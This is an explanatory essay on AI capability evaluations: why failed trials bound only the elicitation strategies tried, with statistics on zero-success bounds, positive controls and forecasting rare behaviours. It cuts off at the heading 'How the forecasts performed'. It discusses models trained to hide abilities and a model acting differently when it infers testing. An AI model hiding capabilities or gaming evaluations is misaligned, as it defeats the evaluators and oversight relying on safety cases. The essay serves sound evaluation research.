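# Failed capability tests and untried elicitation strategies: what a confidence bound covers

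## What "it failed" and "it cannot" each claim

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers run these evaluations, often on tasks where success would be dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. Part of the work is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. This takes effort because the same model can fail a task when asked one way and complete it when asked another. If a model fails every trial, testers can calculate a statistical upper bound on its success rate, but the bound applies to the way of asking that they used. How far it extends to untried ways of asking is a separate question.

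Suppose evaluators want to know whether a language model can find and exploit a flaw in a web server. They write one prompt, connect the model to one program that lets it type commands, and run 300 trials. The model fails all 300, and the evaluators report that it cannot do the task. A standard calculation puts the success rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to the prompt and program they used, but saying the model "cannot" do the task also rules out success with prompts and programs they didn't try.

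### The parts of an elicitation strategy

An elicitation strategy is one complete way of getting a model to do a task, and the prompt is its most familiar part. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes a prompting method as a function that turns a question into an input. For example, the numbers 23 and 34 can become "What is 23 + 34?" or a request for the sum of 23 and 34, and a tester can put a few solved sums before either.

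The scaffold is the software around the model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes or try again. In the web-server case, one scaffold might run each command the model writes, return any error message and prompt it for a correction, while a simpler scaffold would stop at the first error.

Decoding settings are easier to overlook. A language model computes a score for every possible next fragment of text, and the decoding settings determine how the software uses those scores to pick one. At a "temperature" of 0, the software picks the fragment with the highest score, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. A contributor to the discussion thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, could give a wrong answer on every run at temperature 0, even where sampling at temperature 1 and ranking the outputs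 would give the right answer nearly every time. If the 300 trials in the example used temperature 0 and an unchanging server, they would amount to one trial repeated 300 times.

The number of attempts is also part of the strategy, because a user who tries many times may be likely to succeed even if each attempt rarely works. Suppose the model succeeds in 1% of single attempts, which is about the highest rate consistent with the 300 failures. A user who makes 100 independent attempts and can recognise a success then has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

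Fine-tuning means training the model further, for instance on a few dozen worked solutions to similar exercises. Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned model as a new model because its parameters have changed, but they take success after a little training as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. When assessing risk, it makes sense to treat fine-tuning as part of the elicitation strategy, because anyone who can train the model can use the result.

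### The quantifier that the trials did not test

Let $p(s)$ be the probability that one trial with strategy $s$ succeeds. Let $T$ be the strategies that the evaluators tried, and let $S$ be the strategy set, meaning all the strategies that the claim is about. Let $\varepsilon$ be a success rate low enough to ignore. "It failed", read generously as a claim about rates and not only about 300 past events, then means that $p(s)$ is low for the strategies tried:

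$$p(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s \in T$$

"It cannot" means that $p(s)$ is low for every $s$ in the strategy set:

$$p(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s \in S$$

This is the same as setting an upper bound of $\varepsilon$ on the best strategy in $S$. The two formulas differ only in whether they use $T$ or $S$, but in the web-server case $T$ has one member and $S$ may have millions.

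Failed trials with one strategy cannot by themselves show that a model lacks a capability. Suppose model A succeeds 0.1% of the time with the evaluators' strategy and never does better with any other. Model B does equally well with that strategy, but succeeds 90% of the time when the prompt includes a worked example. Each model has about a 74% chance of failing all 300 trials, so that result gives the evaluators no reason to think they have A rather than B. Another 30,000 trials with the same strategy wouldn't either. They need an additional premise that connects the untried strategies to the tried one.

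The threshold $\varepsilon$ is needed because requiring a zero chance of success would make "cannot" almost always false. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every fragment of text at random. It has a tiny chance of printing any given answer, but hardly anyone would credit it with abilities for that reason. How low $\varepsilon$ should be depends on the task, since for some harmful outputs even a single success is a concern.

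### Exhibiting and possessing a capability

The strategy set $S$ also needs a limit. If it contains every possible prompt, some prompts will include the answer, and there will be very little a model "cannot" do.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide known abilities. Their paper, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task, which often depends on the prompt and the formatting. A model possesses a capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In their example of translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one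 that contains a French–English dictionary is not.

A model exhibits a capability under a particular strategy, but it possesses the capability if any suitable strategy exists. Denying possession therefore means claiming that no reasonable prompt works, which is the inability claim with $S$ restricted to reasonable prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, since a hard-to-find prompt might work better. They call a capability hidden from a developer if such a prompt exists and the developer does not know it.

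Greenblatt and colleagues offer this as an informal account, and much depends on what counts as "reasonable". A full dictionary clearly supplies the capability and a polite instruction clearly does not, but ten translated words or a page of grammar would fall somewhere between. If the worry is misuse, one workable way to draw the line is to ask who has to write the prompt. A prompt that contains the missing expertise is no help to a person who lacks it, so it does not belong in that person's strategy set, though it may belong in an expert's. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that their definition does not capture capabilities that users with access to a model's parameters could bring out with a little fine-tuning. Two people can agree on every success rate and still disagree about whether the model "can" do the task, because they have different strategy sets in mind.

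The philosophers Harding and Sharadin arrive at a similar structure from the literature on human abilities. They separate competence from performance. An expert on Ming vases who misjudges one in bad light has not lost the ability to spot forgeries. They attribute to most machine-learning practitioners the view that a model is able to do a task if there are some background conditions (prompt, decoding settings and so on) in which it does the task reliably. They think this is too generous. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding.

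So they count only outputs that are best explained as attempts at the task, and they require the model to succeed reliably when it makes such attempts. To check whether an output is an attempt, they vary the input. If the model is adding, its output should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign.

This clarifies what counts as a success, but it does not make failures easier to interpret. Harding and Sharadin recommend that the evaluator try several sets of background conditions and count the model as unable if no set exists in which it succeeds. The evaluator then has to infer from failures in the sets tried that the model would fail in every set, which is the same inference the web-server evaluators made.

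### The GPT-3 debate of 2020

The difference between the two claims became a public argument in the summer of 2020, when OpenAI gave selected users access to GPT-3. The model continues whatever text it receives, so a user sets it a task by writing the beginning of a document. In July the programmer Kevin Lacker reported in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* that it answered absurd questions as if they made sense. For example, it answered that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. He had started every session with OpenAI's default prompt, five sensible questions with correct answers. Lacker wrote that GPT-3 did not quite know how to call a question nonsense, but he also warned that its behaviour could change drastically with the prompt, and that his prompt gave no examples of nonsense questions.

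Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded by changing the prompt. He added an opening that described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. He also included two examples of nonsense, and GPT-3 began to give that reply. Arram Sabeti, another early user, tested the approach further in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. With more examples in the prompt and the temperature at 0, GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Those 29 include a question about how a computer hard drive works, which GPT-3 rejected until Sabeti noticed that both of the "how" questions in his prompt were nonsense and added two sensible ones.

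*GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, August 2020), an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, argued that the system had no idea what it was talking about. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague ran their prompts. One described a thirsty person with a cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) later reported 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed responses across all 157 tests. The tests covered about 80 distinct examples. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis) reports that all but nine of these were run at two decoding settings, one of them temperature 0. The protocol therefore hardly varied the wording of each problem and varied the decoding only a little.

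Marcus and Davis knew that rewording a prompt could turn a failure into a success. In an example they published, GPT-3 chose "safe" when a longer prompt presented the juice problem as a choice between "dangerous mixture" and "safe mixture". (One correct choice between two options is weak evidence, since a random guess would be right half the time.) They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will give the right answer. This is a serious problem for ordinary users, who gain nothing from the model if they must already know the answer to pick the prompt. It offers less reassurance about misuse, because an attacker can often check the output, for example by running an exploit, and can keep trying prompts until one works.

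They also argued that GPT-3 learns how words relate to other words and nothing about the world. If that were right, it would apply to every prompt, so it could support "cannot". But it would need its own evidence, because a list of failures under particular wordings does not establish it.

The essayist Gwern Branwen had by then stated the opposing view on Twitter, and a commenter copied it into the forum thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020) on 18 July: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Branwen added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. In *GPT-3* (2020), a post about generating story openings, Sabeti likewise wrote that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work.

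The maxim is logically correct. One strategy with a high success rate refutes the claim that all strategies have low ones, and no number of failures with the tried strategies can prove that claim while others remain. But showing that a capability is present also requires establishing that the successes are successes at the task in question. Davis (2022) suspected that the "yo be real" prompt was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, not sense from nonsense. He tried a variant that also allowed the answer "I don't know". GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, an odd but meaningful question. On a very small sample, he judged the model better than chance but certainly not reliable. The model may have changed since 2020, but Sabeti had already seen something similar when GPT-3 dismissed the question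 of why Hawaii has so many rainbows. Under Harding and Sharadin's proposed test, a change from nonsense to sense should have changed the output, and there it did not.

The maxim rules out failures as proof that a capability is absent, but leaves open whether they are evidence of absence. An empty result is a good reason to doubt that a model has a capability if the tester's search usually finds the capability when it is there, but a very weak reason if the tester only tried the first wording that came to mind. Gwern's remark about his own record is consistent with treating failures as evidence, since it is a rough estimate of how often more effort turned a failure into a success. However, he gave no count, and one skilled user's experience with one model does not establish a rate for other tasks and testers.

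### Why a mistaken "cannot" is costly in a safety case

In 2020 a wrong "cannot" caused its author some embarrassment. The stakes are higher when a developer relies on the word to release a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) borrow the idea from other industries, including six in Britain, and apply it to AI catastrophes. In their version, the developer has to argue that the probability of a catastrophe during the period of use stays below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%.

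Such an argument needs a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, how, and with what skill, access and resources. The threat model determines the strategy set. A lone amateur with a chatbot account can rephrase prompts and try again many times. A well-funded group that has stolen the model's parameters can also fine-tune it and spend months building scaffolds. The 300 failed trials from the web-server example might be useful evidence about what the amateur could achieve, but almost no evidence about what the group could.

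In an inability argument, a developer claims that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. Clymer and colleagues state the conclusion as being incapable "in any realistic setting", which includes unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. The word "any" quantifies over $S$. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that red teams (the people who probe a system for dangerous uses on the developer's behalf) will likely not discover the best scaffold for a given task. The developer must therefore argue that the red team is good enough compared with the people it stands in for.

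If evaluators wrongly conclude that a model can do something dangerous, the developer pays for safeguards it did not need or delays a release. The opposite mistake is worse, because a developer who relies on inability alone has not shown that monitoring would catch an attack or that the model would refuse to take part in one, since an incapable model needs neither. If the "cannot" is false, the safety case gives no other reason to expect that the harm will be prevented. Greenblatt and colleagues warn for this reason that failures of elicitation could lead to "catastrophic deployment decisions". Users also keep looking for better strategies after release, and together they may put in far more effort than the evaluators did. If one of them finds a strategy that works, the developer can still restrict access to a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back parameters it has published.

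## What zero successes prove mathematically

The evaluators in the web-server example turned 300 failures into an upper bound of about 1%. To get that figure, they assume that every trial has the same probability $p$ of success and that no trial affects another. One trial then fails with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ trials fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 5%, a run of 300 failures would be almost impossible, with a chance of about 2 in 10 million. If $p$ were 0.5%, it would happen about 22% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes the probability exactly 5%:

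$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 300$ this gives 0.99%. Since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$, the bound is approximately $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications use the rule for $n$ above 30.

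| Failed trials, no successes | Exact 95% upper bound | $3/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | (over 100%) |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The usual standard error formula, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, gives zero when there are no successes. The interval then shrinks to a point, as if the evaluators had proved that the model never succeeds. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point this out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation designed for proportions. For 300 trials with no successes, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.26%. The standard error formula also assumes independent trials and can understate the uncertainty when outcomes are correlated. Salako and Zhao (2022) analyse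 this problem for safety-critical software in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*.

The 95% describes the method used to calculate the bound. Whatever the true rate $p$ is, at most 5% of bounds calculated this way will fall below it. This doesn't establish a 95% probability that $p$ is below 0.99%, because a probability for $p$ requires a prior, meaning a view of which rates were plausible before the test.

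The choice of prior matters a great deal when there are no successes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new X-ray contrast agent that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, gives nearly the same figure. But radiologists know that the old agent caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients. With a prior centred on that rate, Winkler and colleagues get 0.11%.

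### Which success rate the bound covers

The formula contains one number $p$, and what that number stands for depends on how the evaluators chose their strategies.

If they ran one strategy $s$ 300 times, then $p$ is $p(s)$. The bound of 0.99% covers that strategy and no other.

Suppose instead that they drew 300 strategies at random from a distribution $D$ and ran each of them once. A program that assembles prompts from a list of openings, hints and examples would define such a distribution. A trial now involves two chance events, since the program first draws a strategy and the model then succeeds or fails with it. The overall probability of success is

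$$\bar p_D = \sum_s D(s)\,p(s)$$

where $D(s)$ is the probability of drawing $s$. This is the average success rate over $D$, and the bound of 0.99% applies to this average.

Zero successes give no bound below 1 for strategies that $D$ never produces. Two models can behave identically with every strategy in $D$ and differ completely with one outside it, like models A and B in the earlier example, so no test results from $D$ can tell them apart. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same argument about prompts in a test and prompts in real use. A clean test result places no upper limit on harm in real use unless the evaluators add an assumption that links the two sets of prompts.

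A strategy that $D$ produces only rarely is hardly better off. Since $D(s)\,p(s)$ is one term of the average, it can't exceed the average, and so

$$p(s) \le \frac{0.0099}{D(s)}$$

If one draw in 20 produces a particular strategy, its success rate is below about 20%. If one draw in 1,000 produces it, the right-hand side is 9.9, which doesn't constrain a probability. After 300 failures, the bound on the average constrains an individual strategy only if $D$ produces it about 1% of the time or more. When there are millions of possible prompts, nearly all of them are left unconstrained.

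Many evaluations fall between these cases. Evaluators might write ten prompts and run each 30 times. If all 300 trials fail, the average success rate across the ten prompts is below 0.99%, and the success rate of the best prompt is below 9.5%. But if the evaluators chose the prompts by hand rather than sampling them at random from a larger set, neither bound applies to an eleventh prompt.

Recent statistical work on AI testing has the same limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who tests an AI agent on tasks drawn from a fixed distribution and records each new kind of harmful behaviour. Its method bounds the probability that the next task will bring out a kind the developer has not yet seen. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they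 catch will belong to a new species. The developer can check the bound after every task and stop once it is low enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence limit. The guarantee applies to the next task drawn from the same distribution. If the tasks expected in use follow a different distribution, the method needs an extension, which the paper provides for known differences.

### A low average with a strategy that always works

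People who want to misuse a model care about the best strategy they can find, and a bound on the average does little to limit that. Suppose 0.9% of the strategies in $D$ always succeed and the rest always fail. The average is 0.9%, which is below the bound. The probability that 300 random draws all miss the working strategies is

$$(1 - 0.009)^{300} \approx 6.6\%$$

This is uncommon, but an evaluator who tests 15 such models should expect it about once. Now somebody else draws 200 more strategies from the same distribution. They find a working one with probability

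$$1 - (1 - 0.009)^{200} \approx 84\%$$

and from then on they can use it every time. The evaluators' bound was correct and their trials were independent, yet the highest success rate in $D$ is 100%.

The share of working strategies in that example is near the highest that 300 failures allow, so the evaluators may just have been unlucky. A lower share makes it more likely that the evaluators fail and the person with 200 draws then succeeds. If 0.25% of strategies always succeed, the evaluators see only failures about 47% of the time, and the person with 200 draws then finds a working strategy about 39% of the time. The chance of both is nearly 19%, close to the maximum for these numbers of draws. The chance is lower at much larger shares because the evaluators would usually find a working strategy, and at much smaller shares because both searches would usually fail.

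Working strategies need not succeed every time to be worrying. Markov's inequality gives the general limit. If a fraction $f$ of the strategies succeed at least half the time, those strategies alone contribute at least $f/2$ to the average. So $f/2$ can't exceed 0.99%, and $f$ can be at most

$$\frac{0.0099}{0.5} \approx 2\%$$

If the average success rate is within the bound, up to 2% of strategies could therefore still work at least half the time, and up to about 10% could work at least one time in ten.

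An average of 0.9% could also mean that every strategy succeeds 0.9% of the time. One run per strategy can't distinguish this from the case where a few strategies always work, because each trial succeeds with probability 0.9% either way. The difference matters a lot to an attacker who can rehearse but gets only one attempt at the real target. Rehearsal will eventually find a strategy that always works if there are a few, but it doesn't improve the attacker's odds if every strategy works 0.9% of the time.

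If evaluators have a fixed number of trials and want to know whether any strategy works, spreading the trials over more strategies is never worse at detecting a success than repeating fewer of them. Suppose 0.9% of strategies always succeed and the rest never do. Evaluators who draw 30 strategies and run each ten times have a 76% chance of missing every successful strategy, compared with 6.6% if they run 300 different strategies once each. If every strategy instead succeeds 0.9% of the time, both designs have a 6.6% chance of seeing no success. However, building 300 scaffolds may cost far more than building 30.

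### The same limit in software reliability testing

Engineers who test safety-critical software have dealt with this problem for decades. To bound the rate at which a program will fail, they draw test cases from its operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs it receives in use, and count the failures. A capability evaluator, who is looking for any success, can use the same calculation by counting successes instead of failures.

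Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence failure-free testing could justify. Some civil aircraft systems were required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In their example, an observer with no prior view who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. To give it a 50% chance of running another billion hours, the observer would need to have already seen it run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

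If evaluators start a capability test with a uniform prior on the success rate and see 300 failures and no successes, the probability of at least one success in the next 300 trials from the same distribution is about 50%. A prior that gives more weight to very low rates would lower this figure, but the evaluators would need a reason to choose it.

These calculations assume that the tests resemble use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that test cases must be statistically representative of operational inputs, and that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than another. They said engineers could not test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the difference between the environments.

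Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, worked out what such a prediction requires. His method takes a bound on the failure rate under the test profile and adjusts it for how often each block of code runs under the new one. It needs several extra assumptions: each fault lies in a single block, a faulty block causes failures in proportion to how often it runs, every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault, and the rates at which the blocks run capture everything relevant about a profile. Bishop admits that the proportionality assumption is open to challenge, since a new profile could feed the same block more of the inputs that make it fail.

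In one of his examples, a program has an opening block followed by two branches of equal length. During testing, 99% of runs take one branch and 1% take the other. If users then split their runs evenly between the branches, the bound on the failure rate becomes about 17 times higher. If the tests had used both branches equally, the bound would have stayed the same when use shifted toward one of them.

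This is an example of an explicit assumption linking tested and untested conditions. The method does not carry over directly to language models because they don't have separate blocks of code for separate tasks. If testers know how common different kinds of input are, they can do something simpler and re-weight their test results. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a way to do this for AI systems. Testers sort the cases into classes and compare each class's share of the tests with its modelled probability in use. That corrects for classes that are too common or too rare in the tests, but not for a class with no test cases, which has no results to re-weight.

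Looking back on their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) distinguished evidence that a program has no faults from evidence about its failure rate. Good engineering practice and formal proof aim to leave no faults, so evidence that they worked makes it more probable that the program is perfect, but does not directly support a particular non-zero failure rate. A program with no faults never fails under any operational profile. "It cannot" is a similar claim because it has to hold for every strategy in the set, while 300 failed trials are evidence about a rate under one distribution. Littlewood and Strigini also noted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, which made doubts about the test equipment and the scoring more important. More trials would not help evaluators whose scoring program does not detect a working exploit.

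### Why the strategy set needs limits

A set that contains every possible prompt includes some that give the answer away, such as one with a complete working exploit for the model to copy into the command line. Without a limit, therefore,

$$\max_{s \in S} p(s) \approx 1$$

for nearly every task that a person has already solved. A highest success rate near 1 then reveals only that the model can copy text.

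A single prompt that contains a solution is enough to bring the maximum close to 1, even when such prompts add practically nothing to the average over $D$. Suppose $D$ produces prompts by picking characters at random from an alphabet of 64, and the shortest exploit is 40 characters long. The chance that a given stretch of 40 characters is that exploit is $2^{-240}$, or less than one in $10^{72}$, so no evaluator will ever draw a prompt that contains it.

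For a misuse claim, evaluators can limit the set to what a given actor could write, as described earlier, or they can estimate how likely such an actor is to find a working strategy within, say, two weeks, rather than the highest success rate in the set. This likelihood is also a rate, and in principle they can sample it by recruiting people who resemble the actor and giving each of them two weeks.

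Each two-week search is then a single trial, so large samples take a lot of work. If ten people search independently and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next person succeeds is 26%. If only one person has searched and failed, the bound is 95%.

### When failures count as evidence about untried strategies

Failures give no bound on untried strategies without an assumption linking those strategies to the ones tested. Evaluators who have reason to accept such an assumption can treat failures as evidence about untried strategies, and sometimes as strong evidence.

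Kaur sets out the calculation. The paper is a preprint that claims no new mathematics, and its contribution is to apply an old result to the design of AI evaluations. The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that some strategy in the set $S$ works reliably, and $H_0$ the hypothesis that none works. Let $q_1$ be the probability that one run of the test procedure produces a success if $H_1$ is true, and $q_0$ the probability that it does so if $H_0$ is true. If $n$ independent runs all fail, the likelihood ratio is

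$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1 - q_1}{1 - q_0}\right)^n$$

The evaluators multiply their prior odds on $H_1$ by $\Lambda$ to get the new odds. The failures barely change the odds if $\Lambda$ is near 1, and make $H_1$ much less plausible if it is near 0.

Suppose a team of experts spends a month trying to get the model to break into the server. They would find a working strategy 90% of the time if one existed, so $q_1 = 0.9$. They can verify a break-in reliably, so $q_0 = 0$. Before they start, the evaluators think it equally likely that a working strategy exists and that it doesn't. The team fails. Then

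$$\Lambda = \frac{1 - 0.9}{1 - 0} = 0.1, \qquad \Pr(H_1 \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 9\%$$

This result covers strategies that the team never tried. An untried strategy in $S$ can work reliably only if $H_1$ is true, so the probability that a particular one does is now at most 9%, down from a maximum of 50%. The failures are informative because we assume that this team usually finds a working strategy when there is one.

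The answer also depends on the prior. Evaluators who started with an 80% probability that a working strategy exists, perhaps because a slightly larger model can do the task, would end at 29%.

Kaur stresses that $q_0$ matters as well as $q_1$. This is clearest when $H_0$ is the hypothesis that the model's risk is acceptably low, which allows for some harmful outputs. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against both risky and acceptable models, a failed run does not help distinguish them. In one of Kaur's illustrations the rates are 90% and 85%, and five failed runs shift the odds by a factor of about 7.6. With rates of 90% and 10%, a single failed run shifts them by a factor of 9.

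### Positive controls and the unit of a trial

To estimate the 90% in the example, the evaluators need a positive control, which is a model known to have the capability. They run the same procedure on it and see how often the procedure succeeds. They can't measure this rate on the model they are testing because they don't know whether that model has the capability. A laboratory that checks drinking water for bacteria similarly runs its test on a sample it has contaminated on purpose. If the test misses the bacteria in that sample, a clean result on the drinking water means little. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build positive-control models, but almost none report how often their procedures succeed on them.

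A small control experiment leaves a lot of uncertainty about $q_1$. Suppose the team finds the capability in nine of ten independent control runs. The estimate of $q_1$ is 90%, but the one-sided 95% lower limit is about 61%. With $q_1 = 0.61$ and even prior odds, one failed campaign leaves a 28% probability that a working strategy exists.

A control's capability also has to be about as hard to elicit as that of the model under test. Kaur gives the example of a model that behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested. If the control does its best in every test and the other model does not, evaluators who rely on the control will overestimate $q_1$ and draw too much reassurance from a failure.

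For a fixed list of prompts, each prompt counts as one trial, provided the prompts are close to independent. In an adaptive campaign, an expert reads each response before deciding what to try next. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the prompts are neither independent nor drawn from the same distribution. To get a second trial, the evaluators have to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over.

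Counting each prompt as a separate trial, when the detection rate applies to the whole campaign, can produce far too much confidence. Suppose a campaign of a hundred prompts finds an existing capability half the time. One failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and, from even odds, leaves a 33% probability that a working strategy exists. An evaluator who treated the hundred prompts as a hundred trials with $q_1 = 0.5$ would calculate a ratio of $2^{-100}$ and consider the question settled. Kaur calls this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the framework in their own favour.

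How low the ratio should be depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, that regulator should want a ratio of 0.01 or less. Two independent failed campaigns are enough if $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0, but five are needed if $q_1$ is only 0.61.

### Capabilities that the procedure would rarely find

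Kaur compares a model that can produce a harmful output under some elicitation procedure with one that can't under any, and writes that a null result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, however many trials there are. Kaur's reason is that success is rare, so both models would be expected to produce nothing. This holds only where working strategies are rare under the procedure and the number of trials is small compared with $1/q_1$. If it held generally, failures would hardly ever bear on total incapability, which would contradict the example of the expert team.

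If each prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the capability, 300 failures give a ratio of 0.97, which is close to 1, and 30,000 failures give 0.05. A single failed campaign by the expert team gives 0.1. All three figures come from Kaur's formula with $q_0$ set to zero.

Ruling out rarer successes soon takes more prompts than a fixed list contains. Kaur calculates how many clean results it takes to shift the odds tenfold from a given harm rate toward half that rate. At 1% it takes 458 prompts, fewer than the 520 in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. At 0.01% it takes about 46,000. By contrast, a single reproduced success is strong evidence that the model has the capability, as long as false positives are rare.

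The difficult case is one where evaluators don't know whether a capability would be easy or hard to find. Suppose that among models with the capability, the team would find it 90% of the time in half of them and practically never in the other half, perhaps because it appears only after a kind of fine-tuning that the team does not use. The probability that one campaign fails on a capable model is then

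$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.55$$

and from even odds, a failed campaign leaves a 35% probability that the model has the capability. If the evaluators' positive control came from the half that is easy to find, they would measure $q_1 = 0.9$ and report 9%. Repeating the campaign barely helps. Even a hundred failures would leave the probability at about 33%, because the team would go on missing the same capabilities. To bring it lower, the evaluators would need a different procedure with a real chance of finding them.

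## Forecasting untested prompts from tested ones

A single failed trial doesn't show how likely the model was to succeed. One prompt may have a success rate of 1 in 500 and another 1 in a billion, but both will usually fail if evaluators run them once. If evaluators could measure these small rates, they could see how quickly the best rate rises as they try more prompts. They could then use that trend to predict the best rate among prompts they haven't tried.

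In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They were concerned that failures too rare to show up in testing can still occur in use, because an evaluation typically has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of queries a day.

### From the ten best prompts to a predicted maximum

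The method starts with the *elicitation probability* of each tested prompt, which is the probability that one output sampled for that prompt shows the behaviour. This is the success rate $p(s)$ when only the prompt varies. Evaluators can estimate it by sampling many outputs and counting successes. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, they can also calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token in the sentence.

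They then convert each probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

A higher probability gives a higher score. Evaluators take two logarithms because a probability can't exceed 1, while $\psi$ can be any number. They can therefore extend a straight line through the scores as far as they like, and every point on it will convert back to a valid probability.

Next, they rank the prompts by score. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, which statisticians call the survival probability. For the ten highest scores, the evaluators plot $\ln S$ against $\psi$ and fit a straight line by ordinary least squares:

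$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The slope $a$ is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. To forecast the best of $n$ prompts, the evaluators look for the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S = 1/n$ and solving gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

It follows that $-\ln p_n$ is proportional to $n^{1/a}$, so it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

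The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest draw approaches one of three families. In one of them, the Gumbel family, $\ln S$ becomes a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues argued, without proof, that elicitation scores belong to this family. Their argument was an analogy with how regularly a language model's prediction error falls as its training grows. They then checked how well the forecasts worked.

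Suppose evaluators test 1,000 prompts. The top 1% have a success rate of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1%, which is a single prompt, reaches 0.001. The value of $-\ln p$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. (A real forecast would use ten points instead of two.) If the trend continues:

| Number of prompts $n$ | Share of prompts at this level | $-\ln p_n$ | Forecast $p_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
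| 100 | top 1% | 9.21 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | top 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | top 0.01% | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | top 0.001% | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | top 0.0001% | 2.91 | 5% |

Evaluators who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would most likely see only failures. But the forecast success rate for the best of 100,000 prompts is about 2%, which is high enough to matter to somebody who can keep trying.

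The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts it relies on. If the best of the 1,000 prompts had a rate of 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 6%. At a rate of 0.0005, it would be about 0.6%. The forecast is also a best estimate with no confidence limit. Jones and colleagues acknowledged that using ten points makes the method sensitive to chance, and listed uncertainty estimates among the improvements they wanted.

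### How the forecasts performed

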